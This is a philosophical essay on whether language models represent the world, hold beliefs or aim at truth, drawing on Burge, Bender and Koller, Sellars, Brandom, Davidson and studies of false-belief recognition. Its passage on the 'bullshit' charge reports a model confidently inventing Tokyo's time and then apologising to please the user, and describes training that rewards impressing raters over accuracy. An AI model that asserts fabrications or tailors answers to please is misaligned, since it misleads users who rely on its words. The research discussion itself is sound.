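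For Burge, representation begins with perceptual constancies, the capacities to perceive a thing's size, shape, colour or position as the same while its effect on the senses changes. Size is a simple example. An object of height *s* at a distance *d* takes up an angle in the field of view of roughly

θ ≈ s / d (in radians)

so a person 1.8 metres tall fills about 20 degrees at five metres and about 10 degrees at ten. A device that detects angles registers something shrinking. A visual system with size constancy combines the angle with signs of distance, in effect multiplying θ by *d*, and its estimate stays near 1.8 metres as the person walks away. The same angle could have come from a child standing closer. The estimate therefore goes beyond the stimulus, and it will be wrong if the system misjudges the distance.

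Burge's theory places the difference in the inner process, while teleosemantics places it in the past. Engineers designed the thermostat's metal strip to respond to the temperature of the room, so according to teleosemantics the strip can misrepresent that temperature, but according to Burge it only registers warmth. History still matters in Burge's account, because he holds that patterns of interaction with real sizes and shapes help determine what a perceptual state is about.

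Burge's theory concerns perception, which a model that receives only text does not have. The nearest equivalent would be a state that stays the same when the words change but the subject does not. Researchers who traced the workings of Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku found something like this. Goldstein and Levinstein report that the same core features became active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and that language-specific parts of the network handled only the final translation. These features could still be responding to a pattern common to texts in the three languages, rather than to anything the texts are about.

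### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee 2026) summarizes their definitions: form is the observable side of language, such as marks or sounds, and meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training data contain only form.

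In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the castaways. The octopus has never seen a coconut, and Bender and Koller conclude that its replies mean nothing, even if the castaway finds meaning in them. They also expected it to fail on new subjects, such as how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, observe that language models often answer such questions plausibly. This counts against the prediction about performance but not against the claim about meaning.

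Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm intuition about the octopus, so they work through the conditions that various theories place on representation:

- The state carries information about the thing.
- It affects what the system does.
- It takes part in recognisable patterns of reasoning.
- Its structure mirrors that of the thing.
- It results from some process of selection.

The octopus clearly meets the condition on information, since it can predict what the castaways will say about the catapult. Whether it meets the others depends on what is going on inside it, which the story doesn't describe. They add that a clever enough octopus could infer what kind of world would produce such messages, much as scientists infer things too small to see. They argue that language models meet all five conditions, but allow that a robot vacuum cleaner might meet some to a lesser degree.

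Coelho Mollo and Millière defend a narrower claim, which does not require a model to understand anything. They ask whether its states can be about things outside language without anyone interpreting them, and they set two requirements. The states must carry information about those things, and a selection process must have preserved the states because they carried it. Text carries this information indirectly, because people who live in the world wrote it. Most people who talk about enriched uranium also rely on indirect links, since they have never been near any. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a language model depends on such links for everything, which no animal does.

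### Predicting text or representing the world

The selection requirement is harder to meet. Pretraining preserves whatever helps a model predict the next token, so the model's states seem to have the function of indicating text. Some philosophers think this is their only function. According to Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, Quentin Ruyant concludes that a model represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, not the world.

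That conclusion does not follow from the training objective alone. Natural selection favoured frogs that left descendants, but a cell in a frog's eye contributed to this by detecting prey, not by representing descendants. Similarly, a network's task may be to predict text while some of its states contribute by indicating what the text is about. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a physics textbook, which is easier to predict with some grasp of physics. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer from a model's training in token prediction that it does nothing but predict tokens.

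The clearest evidence comes from a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", without any description of the board or the rules. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes could read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When the researchers altered the activations for a square, the model's choice of moves changed to suit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite such models as tentative support for the idea that predicting text can be enough, at least in limited domains. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the rules of Othello resemble a grammar, since they allow some sequences of moves and forbid others. The model's states could be about the board or about which lists are well formed, and the two hardly differ in Othello. The difference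 is much larger in ordinary writing, because a novel or a mistaken textbook can be just as predictable as an accurate one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns post-training. The people who rank a model's answers are typically told to favour truthful ones, and whether an answer is truthful depends on how the world is. If training preserves a state because it leads to true answers, the state acquires a function that involves the world. It then misrepresents the world when it leads to a false answer.

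The frog's pellet raises the same problem for models trained on human ratings. Raters can reward only what they take to be true, and in most of their rankings "true" and "convincing to a rater" pick out the same answers. The training history distinguishes between the two only in cases where they differed and truth determined the ranking. Automatic checks are a clearer case, because whether a computer program runs or crashes doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. What a training method rewards therefore affects what a model's states mean as well as how accurate they are.

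Adding cameras or a body would not settle the question. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The network would have far more information about coconuts than the octopus, but its task would still be to continue a sequence. They see more promise in recent robots whose training rewards successful movements, because some of the robots' internal states persist through training by helping to bring about a result in the world.

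### Must a speaker intend something?

Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise another objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a definite meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says that a bat is stuck there. Her listeners all assume she means a cricket bat. Most people would judge that she said something false, so her intention must help determine what she said. On their view, a language model has no such intentions, and its sentences are like words that an ant happens to trace in the sand. People who learn from these sentences are usefully pretending that a competent speaker wrote them.

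One technical point that Hattangadi and Schoubye offer in support of the claim about intentions is weak. They say that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether it refers to the animal or to the sports equipment. This is true of the initial vector, but each layer then revises that vector in light of the surrounding words, as Millière and Buckner explain, so the activations for "bat" can differ between a sentence about a cave and one about a cricket match. The information needed to tell the two senses apart may therefore be present, though a difference in activations is not yet an intention.

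Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen reject the demand for such intentions. Hattangadi and Schoubye retell their example, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She had never heard of Peano before, and in fact Gödel proved it. When she repeats the claim, she says something false about Peano, because she got the name from a community that uses it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words can refer in the same way, since its training text also has a history of use.

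Hattangadi and Schoubye answer with Kripke's requirement that people who pick up a name intend to use it as others do. Kripke required this because someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. But this example shows only that a contrary intention can break the chain of reference, not that a speaker needs an intention to preserve it, and a model without intentions has not decided to rename anything. Millière and Buckner report two similar replies. Steffen Koch argues that a model's design can replace the intention because it makes the model continue existing patterns of use, and Jessica Pepp argues that mechanical repetition is enough. These replies work less well for new names. A model can draw a picture out of typed characters and name the picture's parts, and then there is no earlier use of those names for it to continue.

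Jumbly Grindrod's approach relies on the functions of words. On his reading of Millikan, as Reynolds reports it, a word has a function that explains why speakers and hearers keep reproducing it. "Cow" survives because it helps people coordinate about cows. Such functions could give a model's sentences meaning even if none of its internal states represents anything, much as the printed scale on a thermometer gives meaning to the height of the mercury. Conversely, Goldstein and Levinstein note that a person who recites French phonetically has beliefs whether or not the French sentences mean anything when that person says them.

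Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose writings match English word for word but have very different meanings. A model trained on those writings would end up with the same weights as one trained on English, so they conclude that models respond to statistical proxies for meaning. Someone who holds the function view can accept that the weights would be the same. The network on the sensor and the network on the radio play also had the same weights, but their numbers related to the room in different ways. If content depends on history, models with identical weights but different histories can have different contents.

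### What function adds to tracking

On this view, a thermometer stuck on a warm reading gives a false reading on a cold morning because its function is to show the temperature. A stone on the windowsill does not have the function of indicating anything, so it cannot be wrong, however closely its temperature matches the room's. The two therefore differ in kind, and the difference is whether they have a history of design, learning or selection.

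Machines can have the kind of history that gives a state a function, and on this view thermometers already do. But having a function does not make a state accurate. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals often react to predators that are not there, because a false alarm harms them much less than a missed attack. The states behind these reactions still mean that a predator is near, even though they are often false. A trained network could likewise have states that are about the world but track it badly.

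Burge's requirement is stricter and would exclude the thermometer, but not necessarily all artificial systems, since engineers can build ones that estimate an object's real size from its apparent size and distance. Function also sets only a weak standard. The stuck thermometer ought to read lower only in the sense that a blocked drain ought to let water through, and many philosophers think a false belief is wrong in a stronger sense.

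## The view that belief is distinguished by aiming at truth

A person who believes that snow is black is mistaken in a way that a blocked drain is not. A person who only imagines black snow, or assumes it for the sake of argument, has made no mistake. The British philosopher Bernard Williams summed up this contrast in 1973 by saying that belief aims at truth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* surveys the debate over what this means.

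If Williams was right, a good connection to the facts is not enough for belief. Suppose a trainee accountant is practising on a sales report she thinks is invented, and assumes whatever it shows for the sake of the exercise. In fact the report is real, so what she assumes changes with the company's sales, and her assumption passes the tests of sensitivity and adherence. Yet she doesn't believe the sales are what she assumes. Philosophers disagree about whether her assumption lacks a certain inner process or a standard that applies only to beliefs.

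### Believing at will

Williams argued that nobody can believe something simply by deciding to. If people could, they would know that they could acquire a belief whether or not it was true, so they couldn't regard the new state as their view of how things are. A large reward for believing that today is not sunny gives someone a reason to try to cause the belief by drawing the curtains or visiting a hypnotist, but thinking about the money will not produce it.

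Nishi Shah and David Velleman emphasise a related fact, which philosophers call transparency. Someone who asks herself whether to believe that it is sunny finds that she can answer only by asking whether it *is* sunny, whereas the answer to whether to imagine a sunny day depends on what the imagining is for. A similar contrast appears in speech. "I assume that it is raining, but it isn't" makes sense, but "I believe that it is raining, but it isn't" sounds absurd, even though both halves could be true.

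Transparency applies only when people deliberate about what to believe. They form many beliefs without deliberating, and wishes and fears can influence those beliefs.

### A purpose, a norm or a description

Velleman understands the aim as a real purpose. Sometimes it is the person's own, as when a juror tries to work out who is telling the truth. More often it belongs to cognitive systems that automatically form and revise beliefs in ways that tend to make them true. A belief then differs from an assumption in the inner process that regulates it. The trainee's mind does not regulate her assumption for truth, since she would keep it even with proof that the figures were wrong. This account does not rule out a machine having a system that regulates for truth.

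Shah objects that no single strength of regulation fits the facts. Wishful thinkers have beliefs, so the regulation must be weak enough to let wishes in. But when people deliberate, they can treat only evidence as relevant, which suggests regulation strong enough to keep wishes out. Shah's own explanation is that the concept of belief contains a norm:

A belief is correct if and only if what is believed is true.

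Shah argues that anyone who asks whether to believe something is using the concept of belief, and so understands the question as whether to adopt a state that is correct only if the proposition is true. Wishful thinkers don't ask this question, so the norm never comes to mind. Critics reply that people often accept a norm without acting on it, and that Shah needs to explain why people always follow this one when deciding what to believe. Shah and Velleman later combined their views, using automatic regulation to explain belief in general and the norm to explain deliberation.

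Ralph Wedgwood places the norm in the nature of belief rather than in the concept, much as being H₂O is part of the nature of water but not of everyone's concept of it. He compares belief to chess, which exists only where certain rules are in force. A false belief breaks the rule but is still a belief, because the rule applies to it. Wedgwood argues that the norm must be essential to belief because true beliefs are necessarily correct and false ones necessarily incorrect. But a thing can necessarily have a property that is not part of its nature. Socrates is necessarily the only member of the set that contains just Socrates, but belonging to that set is not part of what it is to be Socrates.

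The truth norm is hard to state as a requirement. "You ought to believe something if and only if it is true" would oblige everyone to believe every truth, however trivial. Daniel Whiting replaces "ought to" with "may", so that the norm permits true beliefs and forbids false ones. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss object that this norm can't guide anyone, because people must settle whether something is true before they can tell what the norm permits, and by then they already have the belief. The usual reply is that the norm guides people indirectly, through rules such as "consult experts".

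Other philosophers treat the slogan only as a description of what beliefs do. Frank Ramsey compared beliefs to maps by which we steer. On this approach, to believe that it is raining is roughly to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were raining. Critics point out that people also act on pretences and working assumptions. If the descriptive reading is right, belief needs no special purpose or norm, and a system whose representations guide its actions well enough has everything that belief requires.

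### Guesses and judgments

David Owens argues that belief cannot have an aim of the ordinary kind, because guessing has one and believing is quite unlike guessing. A guesser tries to give the true answer, but can weigh this goal against others, such as saving time or winning a prize, and can choose when to stop thinking and answer. A believer can do neither, because other goals don't compete with truth when people decide what to believe, as the example of the reward for believing that today is not sunny showed, and a belief usually forms as soon as the evidence seems sufficient.

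Shah and Velleman reply that guessing is an act and belief is a state, so it isn't surprising that people control them differently. This explains the difference in timing, but not why a reward carries no weight. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen maintains that the aim of belief can be weighed against other aims. Thomas Kelly raises the further problem that people form beliefs on matters they don't care about, and even on matters they would rather not know about, such as the ending of a film they are about to see. It is hard to find any purpose of theirs that these beliefs serve.

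Ernest Sosa avoids much of this difficulty by separating two things that the word "belief" covers. Some beliefs are states that have the function of being accurate and perform it without anyone trying to do anything. Others are judgments, which a person makes in an attempt to get the matter right. *Judgment and Agency* (2015) adds that the person must be trying to get it right through competence. In Sosa's example, a quiz contestant wants the prize and will lose it if he says nothing, so he gives the answer that seems most likely. He is trying to say something true, but he regards his answer as a guess, so he does not judge that it is true. To judge, he would have to be trying to answer only if he could do so reliably.

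On Sosa's account, Owens is right that ordinary perceptual belief involves no attempt to be right, and Velleman is right that some thinking does. A thermometer's state functions accurately without attempting anything. Whether this makes the thermometer different in kind from a person depends on whether attempting to be right is more than an added layer of regulation that checks how reliable an answer would be before giving it.

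### Papineau's case against a norm of belief

Papineau (2013), in *There Are No Norms of Belief*, accepts that people often ought to seek the truth, but denies that this obligation comes from the nature of belief. Doctors have a moral duty to find out which treatments work, but this doesn't show that belief has norms of its own, just as the duty to drive carefully doesn't show that there is a special "automotive" kind of norm. Papineau thinks there is nothing wrong with a false belief if nothing moral, personal or aesthetic depends on it, as with beliefs about the names of the kings of ancient Assyria or the number of blades of grass on his lawn.

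Papineau also describes John, who has an untreatable cancer that runs in his family. John feels well, assumes he doesn't have it and never gets tested. His false belief spares him distress and harms nobody. Anyone who thinks the belief still breaks a norm has to say how serious that is compared with the distress John avoids. Papineau finds no sensible way to make the comparison and concludes that the belief breaks no norm.

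Papineau compares calling a belief "unjustified" to calling a chess move "best". The best move is the one most likely to win, but a player who doesn't care about winning, and whose opponent would be badly upset by losing, has no obligation to make it. Wedgwood would answer that without the norm that beliefs should be true, there would be no beliefs. Papineau therefore imagines a community of "schmelievers", whose states have the function of tracking the truth, arise from perception and guide action just as our beliefs do, but who have no general rule that such states should be true. He sees nothing that a schmeliever has done wrong when one of these states is false.

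On one account, belief and desire differ in their biological function. A desire has the function of bringing about a particular result, such as getting food. A belief has no such result of its own. Its function is to help select actions that will satisfy whichever desires are active, so it needs to carry information about the surroundings. People therefore evolved to respond to evidence, just as they evolved to blink when something flies at their eyes. Neither fact shows what anyone ought to do, since someone who has bet money on not blinking has good reason not to blink.

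Papineau's argument works well against the claim that falsity by itself always gives people a reason to do something about it. It is weaker against the claim that a false belief is incorrect in the way an illegal chess move is illegal, whether or not anyone minds. But the schmelievers track the truth as well as we do, so if they are possible, truth-tracking doesn't require a norm of truth, even if belief does.

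### Which states of a language model could be beliefs?

Camila Hernandez Flowerman, a philosopher at Bentley University, applies this dispute to language models. She distinguishes views that deny any norm of belief, views that accept one only in a trivial or purely conceptual sense, and views that accept a norm with more force. She argues that if there is a norm in either sense, language models cannot have beliefs or intentions because of their structure. Her argument does not apply if there is no norm.

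Those who think a norm of truth governs belief have to decide what it takes for a norm to govern a state. Papineau notes that it could mean that the norm applies to believers, or that believers must be aware of it and inclined to follow it, as chess players must know the rules. The stricter requirement would probably exclude language models, but it would also exclude babies and dogs, which is a problem unless one agrees with Donald Davidson that a creature without the concept of belief has no beliefs. If the norm only has to apply, a network's structure can't show whether it has beliefs until someone explains what makes the norm apply. A compromise is that a state might be partly belief-like. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) observes that even philosophers who warn against crediting language models with beliefs treat belief as a cluster of separable properties that come in degrees.

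Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose an account of what makes the norm apply. They grant that a model's states represent the world. But in pretraining a model's only task is to predict text, and it might do this most efficiently with a picture of the world that is simple and wrong. Such a picture would not be defective, because it would still help the model predict text. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, so the states of a purely pretrained model are not beliefs.

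This argument may count against human beliefs too. If the wider goal of a selection process always determines when a state is defective, then human perceptual beliefs, which evolution preserved because they aided survival, are in the same position as the states of a pretrained model. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that accurate information serves almost any desire, so truth is a more direct part of what human beliefs are for. Predicting text is different because it also requires a model to predict what mistaken people and invented characters will say.

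Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, Hofweber and colleagues think post-training can supply what is missing if it rewards truthful answers. A camera might have the same effect if its images correct what the model represents. Training on text chosen *because* it is true might also work, but text that merely happens to be mostly true would not be enough. In response to the worry that raters reward only what they take to be true, Hofweber and colleagues point out that human perception raises a similar question.

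Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. The model reads "Is it the case that p?", and as(p) is the total probability it gives to answers that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", while ds(p) is the total for answers that disagree. Its degree of belief is then

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

One way to calculate a model's degree of belief in a claim is to divide the probability it assigns to agreeing by the total probability it assigns to agreeing or disagreeing, leaving out evasive answers. If those probabilities are 0.72 for agreeing and 0.08 for disagreeing, the result is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. But the same formula also gives a number for a purely pretrained model, where it is a forecast of how a text would continue. Since a state could produce 0.9 whether or not it aims at truth, calling the result a degree of belief assumes that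 the state is a belief.

### Frankfurt's "bullshit"

*ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) makes the best-known charge that language models are indifferent to truth. It uses "bullshit" as a technical term, taken from an essay by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to hide it, while a bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose, true or false. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt writes that a bullshitter may not deceive anyone about the facts, but necessarily tries to deceive people about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to.

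*ChatGPT is bullshit* rejects the common claim that language models "hallucinate" when they get something wrong. It also rejects the term "lying", because both terms imply some concern with truth, whereas language models are designed only to give the impression of representing the world accurately. Humphries explains in *Distinction Between Soft Bullshit and Hard Bullshit* that soft bullshit is anything a speaker produces without regard for the truth, while hard bullshit also involves an attempt to deceive the audience about the nature of the enterprise. *ChatGPT is bullshit* holds that ChatGPT produces at least the soft form.

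Soft bullshit requires no intention, so a machine with no mind can produce it. But a talking clock doesn't care about truth either, and it would be odd to call its announcements bullshit when it keeps perfect time. The definition therefore needs to concern the process that produces the words. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) offers a definition of this kind, under which an assertion is bullshit when it is governed by the impression it makes on an audience instead of by the evidence. The clock's announcements are not bullshit under this definition, because its mechanism follows the time.

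DeVilling argues that language models fail to aim at truth because human raters prefer confident, complete and polite answers, and training reinforces whatever raters prefer. In one of his examples, a user asked a model for the time in Tokyo, and it replied that it was 3:47 p.m. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and agreed. DeVilling takes the apology as a belated acknowledgement of the truth, but it was also the answer most likely to please, so the exchange is poor evidence of any regard for truth. His general claim that truth has no effect on the reward is too strong, because raters are often instructed to favour truthful answers. Researchers can measure how much indifference to truth remains after training.

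Even if the charge of bullshit were proven, it would concern what a model says, whereas belief concerns the states behind what it says. A press officer can have ordinary beliefs about a factory leak and still tell reporters whatever sounds reassuring. DeVilling describes a similar gap in a machine. A model assigns 70 percent confidence to each of its answers to 50 questions and gets 35 right, so its internal confidence matches its accuracy. But it states every answer as plain fact, and anyone who trusts the wording will be wrong 30 percent of the time.

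### Does the aim pass from authors to the imitator?

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT aims at truth. On their account, the millions of people who wrote its training text were each trying to say something true, so the text is largely true, and training on it produced a system whose output is largely true. They hold that the writers' intentions both caused this result and help make truth the system's aim. They compare this to the way children absorb the practice of truthful talk by hearing a great deal of it.

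Some who argue that language models can have aims admit that neither of the usual sources of aims, natural selection and design, fits well. A language model has no ancestors, and its designers do not choose the individual weights. They propose a third source, a developmental history in which training keeps the weights that score well and changes those that score badly. They think it would be prejudice in favour of living things to accept that natural selection can create aims but deny that training can.

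The scoring creates a problem for this proposal. Suppose that four-fifths of the passages that complete a certain sentence repeat a popular mistake, and one-fifth give the correct version. In pretraining, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the words that came next. A model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2 has an average penalty of

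−(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits

A model that assigns a probability of 0.99 to the truth and 0.01 to the mistake has an average penalty of about 5.32 bits, so training will favour the model that repeats the mistake. Cappelen and Dever could say that the writers who made the mistake were also trying to be right, so a model that repeats it falls short of the aim it inherited from them. But then the aim comes from the writers alone, and the network's developmental history, which was supposed to explain how it acquires aims, supports attributing a different aim to it.

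Suppose a copyist reproduces an encyclopaedia in a language she can't read. Its authors aimed at truth, and each sentence in her copy is true or false just as it was in the original. But if the original gives the wrong date for a battle, she copies well by keeping the wrong date. The sentences are still held to the authors' standard of truth, while her copying is judged by its fidelity to the original. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever's argument makes it plausible that a model's sentences can be criticised as false, but it does not show that the model's internal states are beliefs.

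Their comparison with children is weaker than it looks, because children do more than absorb talk. A child who has heard that the stove is cold can touch it and change her mind, whatever most people say. She also learns to treat stories differently from reports. A language model's training text contains novels, advertisements and satire as well as encyclopaedias. To predict a story about a moon made of cheese, the model has to go along with that premise, which is much more like supposing than believing. A pretrained model may also keep some record of what is true that stays the same whichever text it is continuing, but the authors' intentions do not guarantee this.

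Emma Borg, whom Cappelen and Dever quote, holds that the norm of a language model's output is plausibility, since the model produces plausible falsehoods alongside truths and invents evidence for both. Cappelen and Dever reply that people are also biased and often talk nonsense, yet nobody concludes that people don't aim at truth. This is a good reply to an objection based on the number of errors, because one can aim at something and often miss. But Borg's point also applies to true answers. If a model gives true answers only because they are plausible, then plausibility explains both its true and its false answers, and an aim at truth adds nothing to the explanation.

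Post-training is a more likely source of such an aim than imitation, since it can reward a true answer over a plausible one when the two differ. But it could still produce something closer to Sosa's quiz contestant than to a person who judges. DeVilling reports that raters tend to mark down "I don't know", which gives a model the same incentive as the contestant to answer every question. Rewarding a model for declining to answer when it was likely to be wrong would remove that incentive.

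## The view that truth-tracking requires answering to reasons and grasping error

A language model that declined to answer whenever it was likely to be wrong would be more reliable than Sosa's quiz contestant, but for Wilfrid Sellars, reliability alone is never enough for knowledge. In his view, people who know something must also be able to justify what they say, so the difference in kind lies in the standards that apply to them.

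In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars holds that an observation report expresses knowledge only if the speaker recognises its authority. Suppose Jones reliably says "This is green" when, and only when, he is looking at something green in good light. His remark has some authority, because a listener can infer that something green is there, much as an observer can infer the temperature from a thermometer. On what Sellars calls the "thermometer view" of observation, which he rejects, this is enough for the remark to express knowledge. Sellars thinks Jones must also know that his saying "This is green" in these conditions is a reliable sign of something green.

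It follows that nobody can know just one thing by observation, and it seems to follow that nobody could ever start to know things that way. Jones would have to learn from earlier observations that his remarks are reliable, but those observations would count as knowledge only if he already knew that his remarks were reliable. Sellars replies that Jones, as a child, said "green" at the right moments without yet knowing anything. As an adult, he remembers those occasions and can cite them as evidence.

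This reply matters for trained machines because the child, who at first merely responded reliably, became a speaker with knowledge by learning. Saying "green" more accurately would not have been enough, since he also had to learn how his remarks relate to lighting, eyesight and evidence. So greater reliability cannot remove the difference Sellars describes, but a learner can overcome it. In his view, calling a state knowledge places it in the space of reasons, where people can be asked to justify what they say. He thought science is rational for a similar reason, since scientists correct their mistakes and can question any claim, though not all claims at once.

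### What follows from "red"

A parrot that has learned to say "That's red" might say it on exactly the occasions when a person would. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, asks what the person has that the parrot lacks. The difference can't be reliable responses, because a thermostat also responds reliably, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. Saying that the person understands the words only restates the question.

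According to Brandom, the person differs from the parrot in knowing what follows from "red" and what it rules out. If the ball is scarlet, it is red, and if it is red, it is coloured and not green. The parrot doesn't connect its words in this way, so it hasn't claimed anything. Nobody can have only the concept of red, since having it means knowing how it relates to other concepts. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says the parrot and the observer do share something important, a reliable disposition to respond to red things. On this account, observation consists of tracking and the ability to use the response in reasoning.

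A language model trained only on text is almost the parrot's opposite. It can produce sentences about what follows from "scarlet" and what "red" excludes, but it has never used either word in response to a red thing. A model with a camera seems to have both abilities, but in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism* (2018), Brandom also argues that to make a claim is to undertake a commitment, and that others can always ask what entitles the speaker to it. Someone who calls a ball scarlet ought to withdraw the claim on learning that the ball is green. A model may withdraw it too, but the pattern of its responses doesn't show whether it ever undertook a commitment.

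Brandom says philosophers ask what would count as understanding, while artificial intelligence researchers ask the engineering question of which abilities could in principle produce it. He hopes his approach will help both groups think about the prospects for understanding in computers, so he doesn't rule it out.

Other followers of Sellars think Brandom gives too large a role to the kind of reliable response that a thermometer also has. McDowell (2018), in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons*, denies that observational knowledge depends on reliability that the observer cannot appreciate. He thinks experience itself can provide reasons, so seeing the red ball does more than cause the speaker to say "red". If he is right, adding a camera to a language model would supply the missing part only if the camera gave the model something like experience.

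### Surprise and the concept of error

Davidson's argument starts from belief instead of knowledge. In *Rational Animals*, he claims that a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and that it can have this concept only if it has language. His example is a man who believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds none. For Davidson, the man's surprise is more than being startled, because he realises that what he believed was false and so has a belief about a belief.

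A thermostat's state changes from "warm" to "cold" when the room cools, but the thermostat does not represent whether its earlier state was mistaken. Pretraining a language model comes a little closer to error recognition because it penalises poor predictions, but the penalty only adjusts the weights. The model need not represent its earlier prediction as wrong.

Davidson thinks the idea of a mistake depends on communication. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with two monkeys that have learned to react to each other's screams as they would to a lion. One evening, in poor light, one monkey reacts to a lion as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey can see both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it has an example of a mistake. A solitary monkey could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but according to Davidson it would have nothing from which to learn that how things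 seem can differ from how they are.

This requirement is much stricter than requiring that a state have a function. Male wasps try to mate with a kind of orchid that resembles a female wasp. On the function view, a state in the wasp's brain misrepresents the orchid, but on Davidson's view, the wasp has no belief about the orchid and so cannot be mistaken about it.

Dogs and small children are harder cases. Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Most people would say that the dog believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson asks how the dog thinks of the tree. The oak is also the oldest tree in the garden and the one the cat climbed last week, and nothing the dog does seems to show which of these descriptions it uses. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* reports David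 Armstrong's reply that we can say which tree a dog's belief is about without saying how the dog thinks of it. Further experiments on what the dog can tell apart might also narrow down how it thinks of the tree.

Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* (2015) that the main argument depends on an ambiguity in "the concept of belief", and it seems to work only if the phrase changes its meaning partway through. In a demanding sense, having the concept means understanding that someone can believe something false, which many psychologists think children can do only from about the age of four. Three-year-olds surely believe things, so it is implausible that every believer has the concept in this sense. In a weaker sense, having the concept means only having some idea of a world independent of oneself, and there is little reason to think that requires language. Roskies also considers an intermediate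 sense, the ability to attribute mental states to others, and argues that evidence from animals and infants undermines the argument there too.

This objection is convincing against the claim that only speakers have beliefs. Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, argues that Davidson is better read as sceptical about whether creatures without language think than as denying it. Davidson himself left open whether anything other than their origin prevents computers from being rational. Even if his argument fails for dogs, only some systems can recognise a mistake *as* a mistake, and researchers have begun to test language models for part of this ability.

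### Telling what someone believes from what is true

A speaker who has the concept of belief in the demanding sense can accept that someone believes a falsehood. Mirac Suzgun and colleagues tested whether 24 language models could do this, using 13,000 questions. They started with 1,000 sentences, half true and half altered to make them false. In one task, the user writes "I believe that", followed by one of the sentences, then asks, "Do I believe that?" The correct answer is yes, whether or not the sentence is true.

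The models often failed to acknowledge a user's belief when it was false. *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that models released from May 2024 onwards were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief than a true one, and older models were 38.6 percent less likely. *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 98.2 percent on true beliefs to 64.4 percent on false ones. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from over 90 percent to 14.4 percent. The models tended to correct the user instead of answering the question.

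The newer models did far better when the believer was somebody else, recognising the false beliefs of "James" or "Mary" 95 percent of the time, compared with 62.6 percent for the user's own. This makes it hard to maintain that they have no concept of false belief. People who ask themselves whether they believe something usually consider whether it is true. The gap may arise because a model treats the user's question the same way and judges whether the sentence is true. Changing "Do I believe" to "Do I *really* believe" also lowered the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on false beliefs from 94.2 to 63.6 percent, though "really" might make a human listener hesitate too.

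Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, studied this sensitivity using ten models with public weights and 18 ways of expressing a belief. They measured the gap in percentage points between a model's accuracy on true sentences and on false ones.

| The user's expression | Average gap |
|---|---|
| "I vaguely remember that" | +50 |
| "I am certain that" | +49 |
| "I believe that" | +28 |
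| "I seriously doubt that" | −14 |

The reversal in the last row makes sense if the models are checking whether the sentence is true. When a user seriously doubts something true, a model that checks it may answer "No", as if the question were whether the doubt is justified. The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. On false sentences, answers that followed an explicit fact-check were right 25.1 percent of the time, compared with 75.8 percent for other answers.

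Nguyen and Salim then added an instruction to the question. For positive expressions such as "believe" and "think", telling the models not to check the facts raised their accuracy on false sentences from 48.3 to 80.7 percent, while telling them to check lowered it to 37.2 percent. They conclude that the models can do the task but often answer a different question. This is probably right, but a program that always answered yes would get a perfect score, so the instruction may have worked partly by making the models more likely to agree. Nguyen and Salim did control for agreement in another experiment, which reduced Llama 3.1 8B's attention to the sentence while it answered. Its accuracy at acknowledging false beliefs rose from 59 to 71 percent, while its accuracy at identifying the same sentences as false fell only from 83 to 80 percent. The other models improved little or not at all, and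 the study did not include the leading commercial models.

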